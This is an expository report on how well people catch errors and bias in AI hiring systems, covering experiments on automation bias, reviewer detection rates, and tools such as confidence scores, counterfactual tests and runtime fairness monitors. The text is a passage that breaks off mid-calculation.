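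In the first experiment, with 448 Americans, 20% of the applicants for teaching jobs were women. The women and men were equally qualified, and the principal hired half of each group. Participants who saw that 80% of the people hired were men judged that the principal discriminated against women, while those who saw that 80% of the people rejected were men judged that the same principal discriminated against men.

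The table gives average ratings from several of the experiments. Higher numbers mean stronger perceived discrimination against the smaller group, and 5 is neutral in the first two experiments listed.

| Decision | Smaller group's share of the pool | Saw the accepted | Saw the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of teachers, same rate for women and men | 20% | 5.64 | 4.53 |
| Layoffs that hit Southerners harder | 30% | 8.07 | 6.57 |
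| Layoffs that hit Northerners harder | 30% | 5.51 | 4.36 |
| College admissions, same rate for both sides of a city | 25% | 5.55 | 4.72 |
| The same admissions, after a prompt to work out the missing numbers | 25% | 4.97 | 4.95 |
| Committee places, equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats | 50% | 4.99 | 5.03 |

In the layoffs, where the "accepted" are the people who kept their jobs, the effect was strong enough to put the average rating on the wrong side of the scale. In the version that hit Northerners harder, 83% of the Southerners and only 36% of the Northerners kept their jobs, yet participants who saw who had stayed gave an average rating of 5.51, slightly on the side of discrimination against Southerners. Ratings were much higher when the layoffs hit Southerners harder, but the framing changed the ratings in both versions.

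Hsee and Li explain the effect by two habits. People judge the group they see and neglect the other one, and they compare what they see with an equal split instead of with the pool. Let $a$ be the smaller group's share of the accepted and $r$ its share of the rejected. Perceived discrimination against that group then depends on $50\% - a$ for people who see the accepted, and on $r - 50\%$ for people who see the rejected. The difference between the two is

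$$(50\% - a) - (r - 50\%) = 100\% - (a + r) = 100\% - 2m$$

where $m$ is the smaller group's share of the pool. (The last step holds because half the candidates were accepted, so that $m$ is the average of $a$ and $r$.) The effect should therefore disappear when the pool is evenly split, as it did in the experiment with Republicans and Democrats. It should also change if people don't expect an equal split. When the smaller group came from Rhode Island and the larger one from the other 49 states, the effect reversed.

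Carelessness and poor arithmetic don't explain the results. In one experiment, the effect persisted among the almost 96% of participants who answered every comprehension question correctly and could work out the missing numbers when asked. Asking participants in general terms to think about the case didn't help. The effect disappeared only when they were prompted to calculate how many people from each group were on the other side of the decision.

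The framing also affected whether people wanted to intervene. In an experiment with real payments, participants learned that a research assistant would grade their essays on the 2020 US election. The assistant had already graded three times as many Biden supporters as Trump supporters and had passed half of each group. Of the participants who supported Biden, 11% asked for a different grader after seeing who had passed, compared with 51% after seeing who had failed. Among participants who supported Trump, the figures were 41% and 16%.

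An overseer of a hiring system could make the same mistake with a dashboard that shows only the shortlist. If women make up 20% of the shortlist, the system may be discriminating, or women may make up 20% of applicants. Selection rates avoid this ambiguity because they account for the number of applicants in each group. The participants were members of the public, so trained overseers might do better, but they would still need those numbers to check their first impression.

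## How well do people catch a system's mistakes when they review applicants one by one?

The participants in the pay-raise studies judged decisions that someone else had already made, and they knew about complaints of bias. Recruiters, by contrast, usually see a score or recommendation while still forming an opinion of an applicant, and often have no particular reason to distrust it.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough scrutiny, can lead to two types of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem, such as a garbled transcript, because the software gave no warning. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by inviting an applicant whom the software scored far too high. People can also show algorithm aversion, disregarding good advice because it comes from software. Or they may follow the software's advice selectively,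 when it fits what they already believe.

### Do people follow biased recommendations?

For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 online workers in the United States screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each vacancy, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth had a CV meant for a different occupation. The software never recommended him, but participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 trials, which the researchers discarded. In the remaining trials, participants had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, so people who paid no attention to race would choose a white majority about half the time.

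Participants first chose without any recommendations. They then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased and severely biased, in random order. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and nobody from the other. To set a realistic moderate level, the researchers had three language models rank CVs by their cosine similarity to the job descriptions, and copied the share of white candidates in the top 10%. The researchers also tested the same bias in reverse.

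The table shows how often the software favoured white candidates and how often participants chose a white majority. The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

| Recommendations | Software, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | Software, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
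| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the software's. They resisted severe bias a little more. A weighted average gives a rough measure of how much:

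$$p = w s + (1 - w) h$$

Here $s$ is how often the software favours a group, $h$ is how often reviewers favour it on their own, $p$ is how often they favour it after seeing the software's advice, and $w$ is the weight they give to that advice. For high-status jobs, $h$ was 0.493. When the software was severely biased towards white candidates ($s = 1$), $p$ was 0.904, so $w$ was about 0.81. Severe bias in the other direction gives the same weight. Human review therefore removed about a fifth of the severe bias. With moderate bias, $w$ was about 1, so review removed practically none of it.

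This does not show that people would invite a clearly worse candidate because software recommended him. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants could use the recommendation to choose between them without picking a worse one. They also had little chance of discovering the moderate bias, because each participant saw moderately biased recommendations for only one vacancy. The researchers had not asked them to look for bias, and had told them that the study was about whether the software's recommendations resembled people's and saved time.

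In an experiment at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested professionals and warned them about the software (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first had members of the public in Italy and Germany play job applicants by adding up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They then trained two models to predict who would be among the top 30%. The "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory model also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers built a similar pair for loans.

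Next, 1,411 professionals (706 in HR and the rest in banking) each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. 460 decided without a model, 474 were given the fair model and 477 were given the discriminatory one. HR participants earned more if an applicant they chose had solved more sums. Those with the discriminatory model knew that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the software much less closely than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, so the warning apparently did not make them more selective.

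Even this weak influence changed how women and men fared. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over men with similar profiles. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the discriminatory model. The fair model did not reduce the bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low reliance as algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the software, and those who had it earned no more on average than those who decided alone. Similarly, Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

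The payments also gave participants a reason not to correct discrimination. In the hiring task, the discriminatory model was right in 91% of cases and the fair one in 85%, though the researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of applicants. A participant who overrode the discriminatory model for the sake of fairness could therefore lose money. Employers create a similar conflict if they judge recruiters only by how well their hires perform.

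### Do they notice the bias?

In one experiment, about 60% of participants failed to report a bias in a hiring algorithm. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, asked 260 German speakers to test software that scored applicants for two jobs, manager and software developer. Most participants were laypeople, and 61% had never been involved in hiring. For each job, they saw eight applicants' photos, names, ages, qualifications and scores, and could change any score with a slider. The software then presented two finalists.

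For 130 participants, the software scored the two applicants with Turkish names about 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never chose them as finalists. The other 130 saw scores without this bias. At the end, the researchers asked everyone whether the decisions had been biased in favour of German applicants and, separately, in favour of Turkish ones.

In the biased group, 54 people (42%) reported a bias in favour of Germans and 76 (58%) did not, which is where the figure of about 60% comes from. But 15 people (12%) in the other group also reported this bias, although there was none. If people who had noticed nothing were equally likely to answer "yes" in both groups, only about a third of the biased group noticed the bias. The question may have prompted some of the "yes" answers, since it named the group that might have had an advantage.

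If each answer counts as one decision, a hit rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 12% give a $d'$ of about 1.0 and a strict criterion of about 0.7. The values in the first pay-raise study were 1.66 and 0.15. The comparison is rough because participants in that study judged single decisions, while participants here judged a whole system. It still suggests that people without a practised rule or a warning are worse at recognising bias and less willing to report it.

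Participants may still have corrected scores without recognising the pattern. Those in the biased group changed the scores slightly more. Across the whole sample, participants tended to raise Turkish applicants' scores and lower German ones. But those who made larger changes were no more likely to report a bias, while those dissatisfied with the two finalists reported it more often.

A hiring manager who raises one Turkish applicant's score may help that person. But if she thinks the mistake was isolated, she has no reason to tell the technician that it affects a whole group.

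People may also be better at resisting a bias they expect. Wilson and colleagues separately analyzed participants who said the recommendations had not been important to them. When severely biased software followed common stereotypes, recommending white candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, it shifted these participants' choices by only 4 percentage points on average. When it reversed the stereotypes, it shifted their choices by 49 points. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the pay-raise studies, in which people underestimated a bias against men.

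### Do people follow advice that matches their prejudices?

The idea of selective reliance comes from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's (2023) research on public-sector decisions. According to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, people in that study followed algorithms more when the advice was negative and about someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, but not in general.

Hiring experiments provide only weak evidence that reviewers' attitudes are related to how much they change scores. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the size of the score changes for each of two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was significant. For the manager job, people with more positive feelings towards Turkish people changed the scores more. Even if attitudes and score changes were unrelated, six independent tests would produce at least one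 significant result about 26% of the time.

They also found that people with more negative feelings were less likely to report a bias. This analysis seems to have included all 260 participants, although half of them had no bias to notice. The resulting model classified 73.5% of people correctly, which is no better than predicting that nobody would report a bias (191 of 260 did not).

Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals what kinds of applicants they preferred before showing them any. People who said they preferred a certain gender or nationality chose applicants from that group more often. But these preferences influenced choices about as much whether people had a fair model, a discriminatory model or no model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the discriminatory model more often when it matched their preferences. That would happen even if preferences and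 advice influenced choices separately, because their combined effect is larger when both favor the same applicant.

For hiring, the experiments show that a reviewer's own preferences still affect the result, so a fair system does not guarantee fair decisions. They do not clearly show that prejudiced people use software differently from others.

### Do experience and training help?

In the experiments that measured experience, it did not help people catch the system's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found that neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring helped predict people's choices, though few of their participants were probably professional recruiters. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants were professionals, and 44% had more than five years' experience, yet as a group they followed both models equally.

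In an earlier experiment, reported in his 2022 dissertation, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied how the quality of AI advice affects recruiters' effort. According to Kaya and Bogers, he found that experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was higher quality. He called the problem "falling asleep at the wheel". A recruiter who expects the software to be right has less reason to read the CV carefully, so improving the software can weaken the check on its remaining mistakes.

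Wilson and colleagues also tested whether an implicit association test would help. In this test, people sort words and pictures as quickly as they can, and their reaction times indicate how strongly they associate one thing with another, such as white people with high status. Employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Some participants took the test before screening CVs and others afterwards.

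The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), a press release about the experiment, reports the benefit as a 13% drop in bias. The paper supports a weaker claim. The order of the tasks significantly changed how a job's status affected people's choices, but none of the follow-up comparisons between specific conditions was significant.

The 13% figure describes a trend. Among participants who took the test first, preference in high-status jobs was 13.0% higher for Black candidates and 12.7% higher for Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the change was in low-status jobs, where preference was 12.6% lower.

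People's scores on the test did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, being reminded of stereotypes may matter more than learning one's own score. A reminder could also change whom people favour without making them better at recognising a biased recommendation. Stereotypes had a similar effect in the pay-raise studies, where they shifted the criterion but not sensitivity.

### Does overriding the software improve the result?

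Frequent overrides don't necessarily mean that recruiters are reviewing properly. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work and let managers hire against its recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more often hired workers who left sooner on average. Some overrides may have been right, but the overall pattern suggests that managers were often mistaken or biased.

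The more favourable evidence comes from the Danish job portal Jobindex. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. For every job, the software suggested 100 candidates, and recruiters could look through this list before searching for themselves. They checked the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695. On average, they contacted about 23 candidates per job.

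Kaya and Bogers calculated the share of women with a CV online who were selected and divided it by the same share for men (a form of conditional demographic parity). A ratio of 0.7 means that a woman with a CV online was 30% less likely to be selected than a man with one. The list could still have more or fewer than 70 women for every 100 men, depending on how many women and men had CVs online.

| Candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
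|---|---|
| All 100 suggestions | 0.642 |
| Top suggestions, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.699 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| Contacted through manual search, list skipped | 0.813 |
| Contacted through manual search after checking the list | 0.876 |
| All contacted, where the recruiter checked the list | 0.854 |

Recruiters' choices from the list were clearly more balanced than the software's top suggestions. For the jobs where recruiters checked the list, the top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710, so the recruiters' choices closed a little over a quarter of the gap to 1. The ratio rose at each step, from 0.650 among candidates whose summaries recruiters viewed to 0.743 among those they clicked on and 0.791 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think this is because recruiters considered candidates more carefully at each step.

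The advantage of combining the software with manual search is less certain. If recruiters had only mixed the software's suggestions (0.710) with candidates they would have found anyway (0.813), the ratio should have fallen between the two, but it was 0.854. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the software's list influenced the recruiters' later searches. But recruiters chose when to use the software, partly based on a job's industry and apparent difficulty, so the jobs they used it for may have differed from the others from the start.

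The published figures suggest that they did. The top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. For all 100 suggestions, the same calculation gives about 0.66 where they checked the list and 0.61 where they skipped it. Recruiters cannot have caused these differences of 0.03 to 0.05, because the software made its suggestions before they did anything. The advantage of the combined method over manual search is 0.041. (The paper gives 0.063 at one point, but that is the difference between 0.876 and 0.813.) The choice of jobs could therefore explain most or all of the advantage.

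Comparing the software's suggestions with recruiters' choices from the same list avoids this problem, but it still doesn't show that recruiters noticed a gender bias, because the search results hid names, photos and gender. Recruiters may have picked up hints of gender from the CVs, or they may have judged experience differently from the software in a way that happened to help women.

It is also unclear how far the ratio should have risen. The base includes everyone with a CV online, qualified for the job or not. If many vacancies are for electricians and few women have that training, even fair selection could give a ratio below 1. But the mix of occupations probably does not explain the whole gap. When Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within 87 job categories, recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in about 85% of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives.

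Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired, but it does know how candidates responded. About 15% responded positively, 14% responded negatively and the rest didn't reply. More balanced lists did not get fewer positive responses, but a positive response shows interest, not ability. A recruiter could make a list more balanced by replacing suitable men with unsuitable women. Nothing suggests that this happened, but these data could not rule it out.

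### Do recruiters know how much they rely on the software?

Recruiters who feel in control may still depend heavily on software. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people involved in recruiting across eight sectors in the United States between September and December 2025. The interviewees used tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and specialised interview software. Most felt that they alone made the hiring decisions and that AI did low-level work.

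Their descriptions of this work often gave a different impression. One recruiter used an AI agent to screen CVs and moved the 15% it approved to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible and the software did only what she told it to. Another said she didn't need to double-check whom her filter had removed, so she would miss everyone it had wrongly rejected, however good she was at judging CVs.

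AI also shaped the material that recruiters used to judge candidates. Some recruiters used it to write job requirements, interview questions and scoring guides, and then to summarise the interviews. One recruiter passed AI summaries on to hiring managers and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best example of managing a team, a manager who reads only the summary may give a low score for leadership and believe that the judgement was entirely their own.

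This also makes reliance difficult to measure. An employer could count how often managers override the software's recommendations, but the software may make no recommendation and still influence the decision by choosing the criteria and the evidence.

Some recruiters reacted to AI in the opposite way, distrusting applications that looked too polished and falling back on gut instinct or a sense of whether someone would fit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this can bring back the biases that many recruiters hoped AI would remove. They also warn that recruiters, especially junior ones, could lose the skills they need to evaluate applicants themselves.

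The interviews cannot show how common these habits are or how many mistakes they cause. The researchers interviewed 19 of the 560 people they contacted through LinkedIn and three others they found through acquaintances and referrals. They relied on what people remembered and were willing to say, and some interviewees left out details because of company policy.

### Why the results differ

Wilson and colleagues measured whether choices followed recommendations, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked whether people had noticed a bias, and Kaya and Bogers measured the balance between women and men. A reviewer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, like the participants who corrected individual scores but didn't report a bias.

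Reviewers also had different alternatives to the software's advice. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose from five people, four of them equally good, so they had little reason of their own to disagree with the software. Jobindex recruiters could leave the list and search the whole CV database, where they found a more balanced group of candidates than they took from the list. A hiring manager who receives only a shortlist cannot search beyond it.

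The cases also differ in how the reviewers' own choices compared with the software's. In the weighted average, a low $w$ moves the result towards $h$, which is an improvement only if reviewers would do better on their own. At Jobindex they did, at least on gender balance, since manual search had a ratio of 0.813. When the managers in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study overrode the test, they apparently chose worse workers. Advice to trust the software less would therefore probably have helped at Jobindex but made those managers' hiring worse.

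People's reasons to look for faults also differed. Wilson and colleagues' participants had no warning and copied moderate bias almost completely. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants were warned and relied on the software much less, but no less on the discriminatory model than on the fair one. The warning may not have caused the lower reliance, because the experiments also differed in their participants, the payments and the way the software presented its advice. Even if it did, it made people more sceptical of the software in general without helping them tell good advice from bad.

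### Only totals showed whether review had worked

Nobody could have discovered these effects by examining one review at a time. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, choosing two white candidates and one Black candidate was defensible, because all of them were qualified. The researchers could see the bias only by combining 1,526 choices and comparing them with choices people made without biased advice.

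A single recruiter would need a long record to see the same thing. Suppose she chooses a white majority for 75% of vacancies when 50% would be fair. Even if every vacancy had the same mix of equally qualified candidates, she would need about 30 vacancies for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Real vacancies differ in who applies, so she would probably need many more.

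Jobindex's records of more than 1.3 million contacts were not enough on their own to compare candidates by gender either, because the company had stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in September 2021 to keep recruiters from considering it. Kaya and Bogers inferred many candidates' gender from their first names, using about 600,000 names of people whose gender the company already knew. The method was highly accurate when it gave an answer, but it could not classify 5.5% of people in the test data. The trends were the same when they used only candidates who had stated their own gender. Both analyses relied on gender information that the company no longer collected.

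The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews said they could not judge their own performance or the software's without feedback on how decisions turned out. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

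## What tools and sampling methods help find a faulty individual decision?

Most reviewers in these experiments had little more than an application and a recommendation to help them find mistakes. Employers can give reviewers more help by using software to check each output and flag suspicious ones, and by having someone choose which files are most worth reviewing.

### Warnings about input quality

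An input warning signals a problem with the material the system has to score. HireVue, which sells interview software, describes one on a help page. If the audio of any answer is too poor to transcribe, the software withholds the score for the whole interview and reports an "Insufficient Data Error". Common causes include quiet speech, a constant hum, very short answers and a very strong accent. The employer can then review the recording manually or ask the applicant to repeat the interview. A retake may remove a hum, but the applicant will still have the same accent, so manual review makes more sense when the accent caused the error.

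A warning like this should catch most nonsensical transcripts, but it misses recordings that are just good enough to pass and still produce serious mistakes. The company's *AI Readiness Guide* gives an average word error rate below 10% in English, but that average could include some very poor transcripts. If 95% of interviews had an error rate of 7% and the rest had 50%, the average would still be about 9%. The overseer therefore needs an estimated error rate for each recording. Even that rate counts all words equally, so a missing "um" raises it as much as a missing "not".

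A high transcription error rate doesn't necessarily mean a wrong score. In *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024) transcribed two sets of mock interviews (1,014 and 414) by hand and with four automatic methods, then trained scoring models on the transcripts. The commercial services were less accurate for some groups in nearly all comparisons, but this did not lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores. This is a group-level result, so a few applicants could still have lost many points from transcription errors.

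Gaube and colleagues' hiring manager also listens for accents that might cause trouble, but an accent alone is a poor predictor of transcription errors. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that, in one speech dataset, several groups of non-native speakers had significantly lower error rates than average, and men had much higher rates than women. Comparing part of the transcript with the recording is safer.

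The manager should probably turn off automatic subtitles when she first watches the video. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated speakers lower when the subtitles contained errors, whatever the speaker's accent. A manager who reads faulty subtitles could repeat the software's mistake while trying to check it.

CVs need a similar check, because a parser can read a multi-column layout in the wrong order. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) describes a system at Alibaba that reconstructs the reading order before extracting anything. A warning about empty fields would catch a CV that the parser could not read at all, but it would miss one where the parser attached the right dates to the wrong employer. A reviewer can find that error by comparing the extracted record with the original.

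### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right. If a system gives a probability $p$ that an applicant should advance, one measure of its uncertainty is the entropy:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy is 1 when $p$ is 50%, 0.97 when it is 60% and 0.47 when it is 90%. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) analyses a rule that hides the system's prediction from the decision-maker if the entropy exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision-maker would see the prediction for the applicant at 90% but not for the applicant at 60%.

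Reviewing the decisions with the lowest confidence can find cases where the evidence is mixed, but it misses confident mistakes, such as a very low score for a clear but wrong transcript. It also works only if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The confidence that language models state is often poorly calibrated. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found this when models screened studies for literature reviews. Models that found nearly all the relevant studies often had some of the worst calibration.

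Sending uncertain cases to people can also widen the gap in error rates between groups, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed. Suppose a system is wrong about 10 of 100 majority applicants and 20 of 100 minority applicants. It flags 20 majority applicants as uncertain, including 8 of the 10 it got wrong, and 40 minority applicants, including only 5 of the 20 it got wrong. After people take over the uncertain cases, the system's error rate on the rest falls to 2.5% for the majority (2 of 80) but rises to 25% for the minority (15 of 60). Whether the minority group benefits overall depends on how well people judge its 40 uncertain cases.

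### Explanations of a score

An explanation might list the factors that raised or lowered a score. In HireVue's scored interviews, an analysis identifies the sentences and phrases that drove the result. An overseer can check whether the applicant said a highlighted phrase and whether it matters for the job. Highlighting won't reveal a good example that the applicant gave but the transcript left out.

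Explanations can also make a biased recommendation look reasonable. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, had 294 people choose between job candidates in three rounds of 20 pairs each. Only the second round included recommendations, which systematically favoured either men or women. Some participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that the other candidate would have been recommended with a higher education score. These explanations mentioned a real difference in qualifications but never gender.

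In Kuhl and Bush's study, participants followed the recommendations 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and only 8 of the 294 (about 3%) noticed the gender bias. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, 42% noticed bias, but they asked participants directly about it, while Kuhl and Bush asked an open question about whether people had noticed anything.

The explanations did affect participants' later choices. In the third round, which had no recommendations, participants who had seen no explanations leaned toward the software's bias, and those who had seen explanations leaned the other way. Neither group had returned to its earlier preferences. An explanation is therefore most useful when the overseer can check it against the file, and least useful as evidence that the decision has no fault.

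### Counterfactual tests

In a counterfactual test, someone changes a detail that should not matter and has the system score the application again. The overseer sees both versions and both scores. If changing only the name raises a score from 55 to 63, the system is using the name or something it infers from the name.

Researchers mostly use such tests to audit a system across many cases. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes 24,024 pairs of fictitious profiles for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Using many names helps because any one name may also suggest an age or social class.

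Employers may have to build their own tests to compare paired applications. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that common fairness toolkits neither generate the pairs nor natively support comparing them.

The test can also cover details other than names. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) applies it to changes in a CV's presentation. Another simple version swaps the order of two CVs. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four language models in an audit chose the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second. When it came first, two of them usually chose the weaker candidate.

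Some systems give the same CV different scores on repeated runs, so comparing single scores for two versions of a CV may not be enough. If repeated scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ points. Averaging ten scores for each version reduces this to 1.3 points, which makes an effect of 8 points easy to distinguish from chance.

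A name swap misses discrimination based on details that stay the same in both versions, such as a school or postcode. It also misses transcript errors, because both versions contain them. For the interview-scoring system, a better test would be to replace the automatic transcript with a corrected one. If the score rises from 48 to 75, the overseer knows that transcript errors lowered it by 27 points.

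### The runtime fairness monitor

A name swap tests only a detail that someone already suspects. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) propose a monitor that automatically searches for changes that reveal a problem. Their main example is a hypothetical university that scores PhD applicants by their previous university's ranking, their grades and a test result. An employee called Unica rejects applicants who score below a threshold unless she finds a problem with the score.

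The monitor uses a definition of individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment. Let $P(i)$ be the score for an applicant with data $i$, $d_{\text{In}}$ the distance between two applicants' data, and $d_{\text{Out}}$ the distance between their scores. The system is fair to a set of real applicants if, for every applicant $i$ in the set and every possible input $i'$,

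$$d_{\text{Out}}(P(i), P(i')) \leq f(d_{\text{In}}(i, i'))$$

The function $f$ sets the largest acceptable gap in scores for a given difference between applicants. The input $i'$ can be hypothetical. If the monitor compared only real applicants, its ability to find unfair treatment would depend on who else applied.

The search for a hypothetical counterpart has five steps:

1. Start with a copy of the applicant's data.
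2. Change the copy and have the system score it.
3. Calculate the fairness score $F = f(d_{\text{In}}) - d_{\text{Out}}$. A negative value means that the gap in scores is too large.
4. If $F$ has fallen, continue from the new copy. If it has risen to $F'$, continue from the new copy only with probability $e^{-\beta(F'-F)}$, where a higher $\beta$ makes this rarer. Accepting some worse copies helps the search escape from dead ends.
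5. Repeat until time runs out, and return the copy with the lowest $F$.

The overseer sees the applicant's score, the counterpart, the counterpart's score, and $F$ divided by the permitted gap. A result of 1 is as fair as possible, 0 is at the limit, and −1 means the gap is twice the limit.

Biewer and colleagues give a toy hiring example with five marks between 0 and 1. John has 0.5 for education, experience, personality and mental ability, and 0.2 for special skills. His overall score is 0.67. A hypothetical applicant, Synclair, has the same marks except for 0.13 in special skills, and scores 0.49. The distance between them is

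$$d_{\text{In}} = \sqrt{\frac{(0.20-0.13)^2}{5}} \approx 0.031$$

In the example, $f(d) = 0.001 + 4d$ at this distance, which limits the gap to about 0.126. The actual gap is 0.18, so $F$ is about −0.054. Dividing by the limit gives −0.43, meaning the gap is 43% above the limit. The monitor doesn't show which score, if either, is wrong, so the overseer has to decide whether John's is too high, Synclair's is too low, or there is a good reason for the jump.

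In the university example, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. One of them, Alexa, scores below the threshold. Her counterpart, who differs only in having attended the university ranked one place lower, scores well above it. Unica then discovers that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which is not the case at her counterpart's.

**The distance measure** determines what the monitor can find, as Adecco's rule against candidates who live far away shows. If the measure includes home address, two equally skilled people in different towns count as different, and a gap between their scores may be acceptable. If it leaves out address, the distance between them is zero and the toy example's $f$ permits a gap of only 0.001, so the monitor would flag almost any penalty. Someone must decide whether location is relevant before the monitor can test whether the rule is fair.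 Biewer and colleagues offer no default measure and call the choice of suitable settings an open research problem.

A negative score proves that the system breaks the chosen definition of fairness, but a positive score doesn't prove that the system is fair, because the search may have missed a counterexample. The monitor also misses unfairness that comes from outside the system it tests. For example, if it varies only the transcript, a garbled answer may pass because similar garbled answers get the same low score. The definition also assumes that the same input always gets the same score, which is not true of every language model. Biewer and colleagues had not yet tested the monitor with decision-makers and did not claim that it was ready for real use.

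Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, take the opposite approach and compare each new case only with past ones. Their monitor stores every input and output, raises an alarm when similar inputs led to dissimilar outputs, and shows the overseer all the conflicting past cases. This avoids implausible counterparts and extra scoring, and monitoring took at most a few seconds per decision, even with large models. But an unusual applicant may have no similar predecessor, so the method depends on luck, which Biewer and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also needs a suitable distance measure.

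Overseers must also be able to use such tools. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) found that earlier runtime monitors had critical shortcomings for human oversight because their developers had not designed them for it. The team's own tool shows its intermediate values in real time.

### Which files to open

Reviewers can't open every file, so the faults they find depend on which files they choose. Borderline scores are an obvious place to start, because even a small mistake can change the result. If the cut-off is 60, a 5-point deduction causes a rejection only when the correct score is between 60 and 65. Reviewers who open files with scores from 55 to 59 would find those cases, but would miss an applicant who deserved 75 and got 35.

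The range of scores treated as borderline also has to be set for each system. *Can AI Judge You?* compared language models' scores with their own yes/no decisions on the same CVs, and the best-matching cut-off ranged from 53 to 73 depending on the model. A score of 60 could therefore be just below the cut-off for one model and well above it for another.

The people who checked AI grading in the study by Faas and colleagues also wanted to look at unusual answers, zero or full marks, and cases where the AI was least confident. These checks could catch some large errors that a borderline check misses. But some people considered starting with the tests that were easiest or most fun to check, which has little to do with where the faults are.

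Files that a tool has flagged are worth reviewing if its warnings are reliable, but they only reveal faults the tool can detect. Complaints can reveal problems nobody anticipated. For example, an applicant may learn that the system recorded her licence as missing. But complaints are a poor measure of how common faults are, because most rejected applicants don't know how the system scored others.

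Reviewing a random sample of rejections can reveal faults that nobody suspects and errors affecting people who never complain. The sample should include people the software removed at each stage, such as those who failed a yes/no question or never appeared in the search results. Ideally, reviewers should judge each application before seeing its score. Their judgement doesn't prove whether an applicant is suitable. Employers could test suitability more directly by admitting some applicants at random.

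Reviewing only the shortlist cannot find a false rejection, because everyone on it has advanced. For example, if a system shortlists 500 applicants and rejects 200 suitable ones, a recruiter who checks the whole shortlist perfectly will find every overrated applicant but none of the 200 suitable people who were rejected.

### How many files to open

If a share $p$ of decisions is faulty and reviewers recognise a share $r$ of the faults they see, the probability of finding at least one fault in $n$ random files is

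$$1 - (1 - pr)^n$$

With 1% of decisions faulty, this gives:

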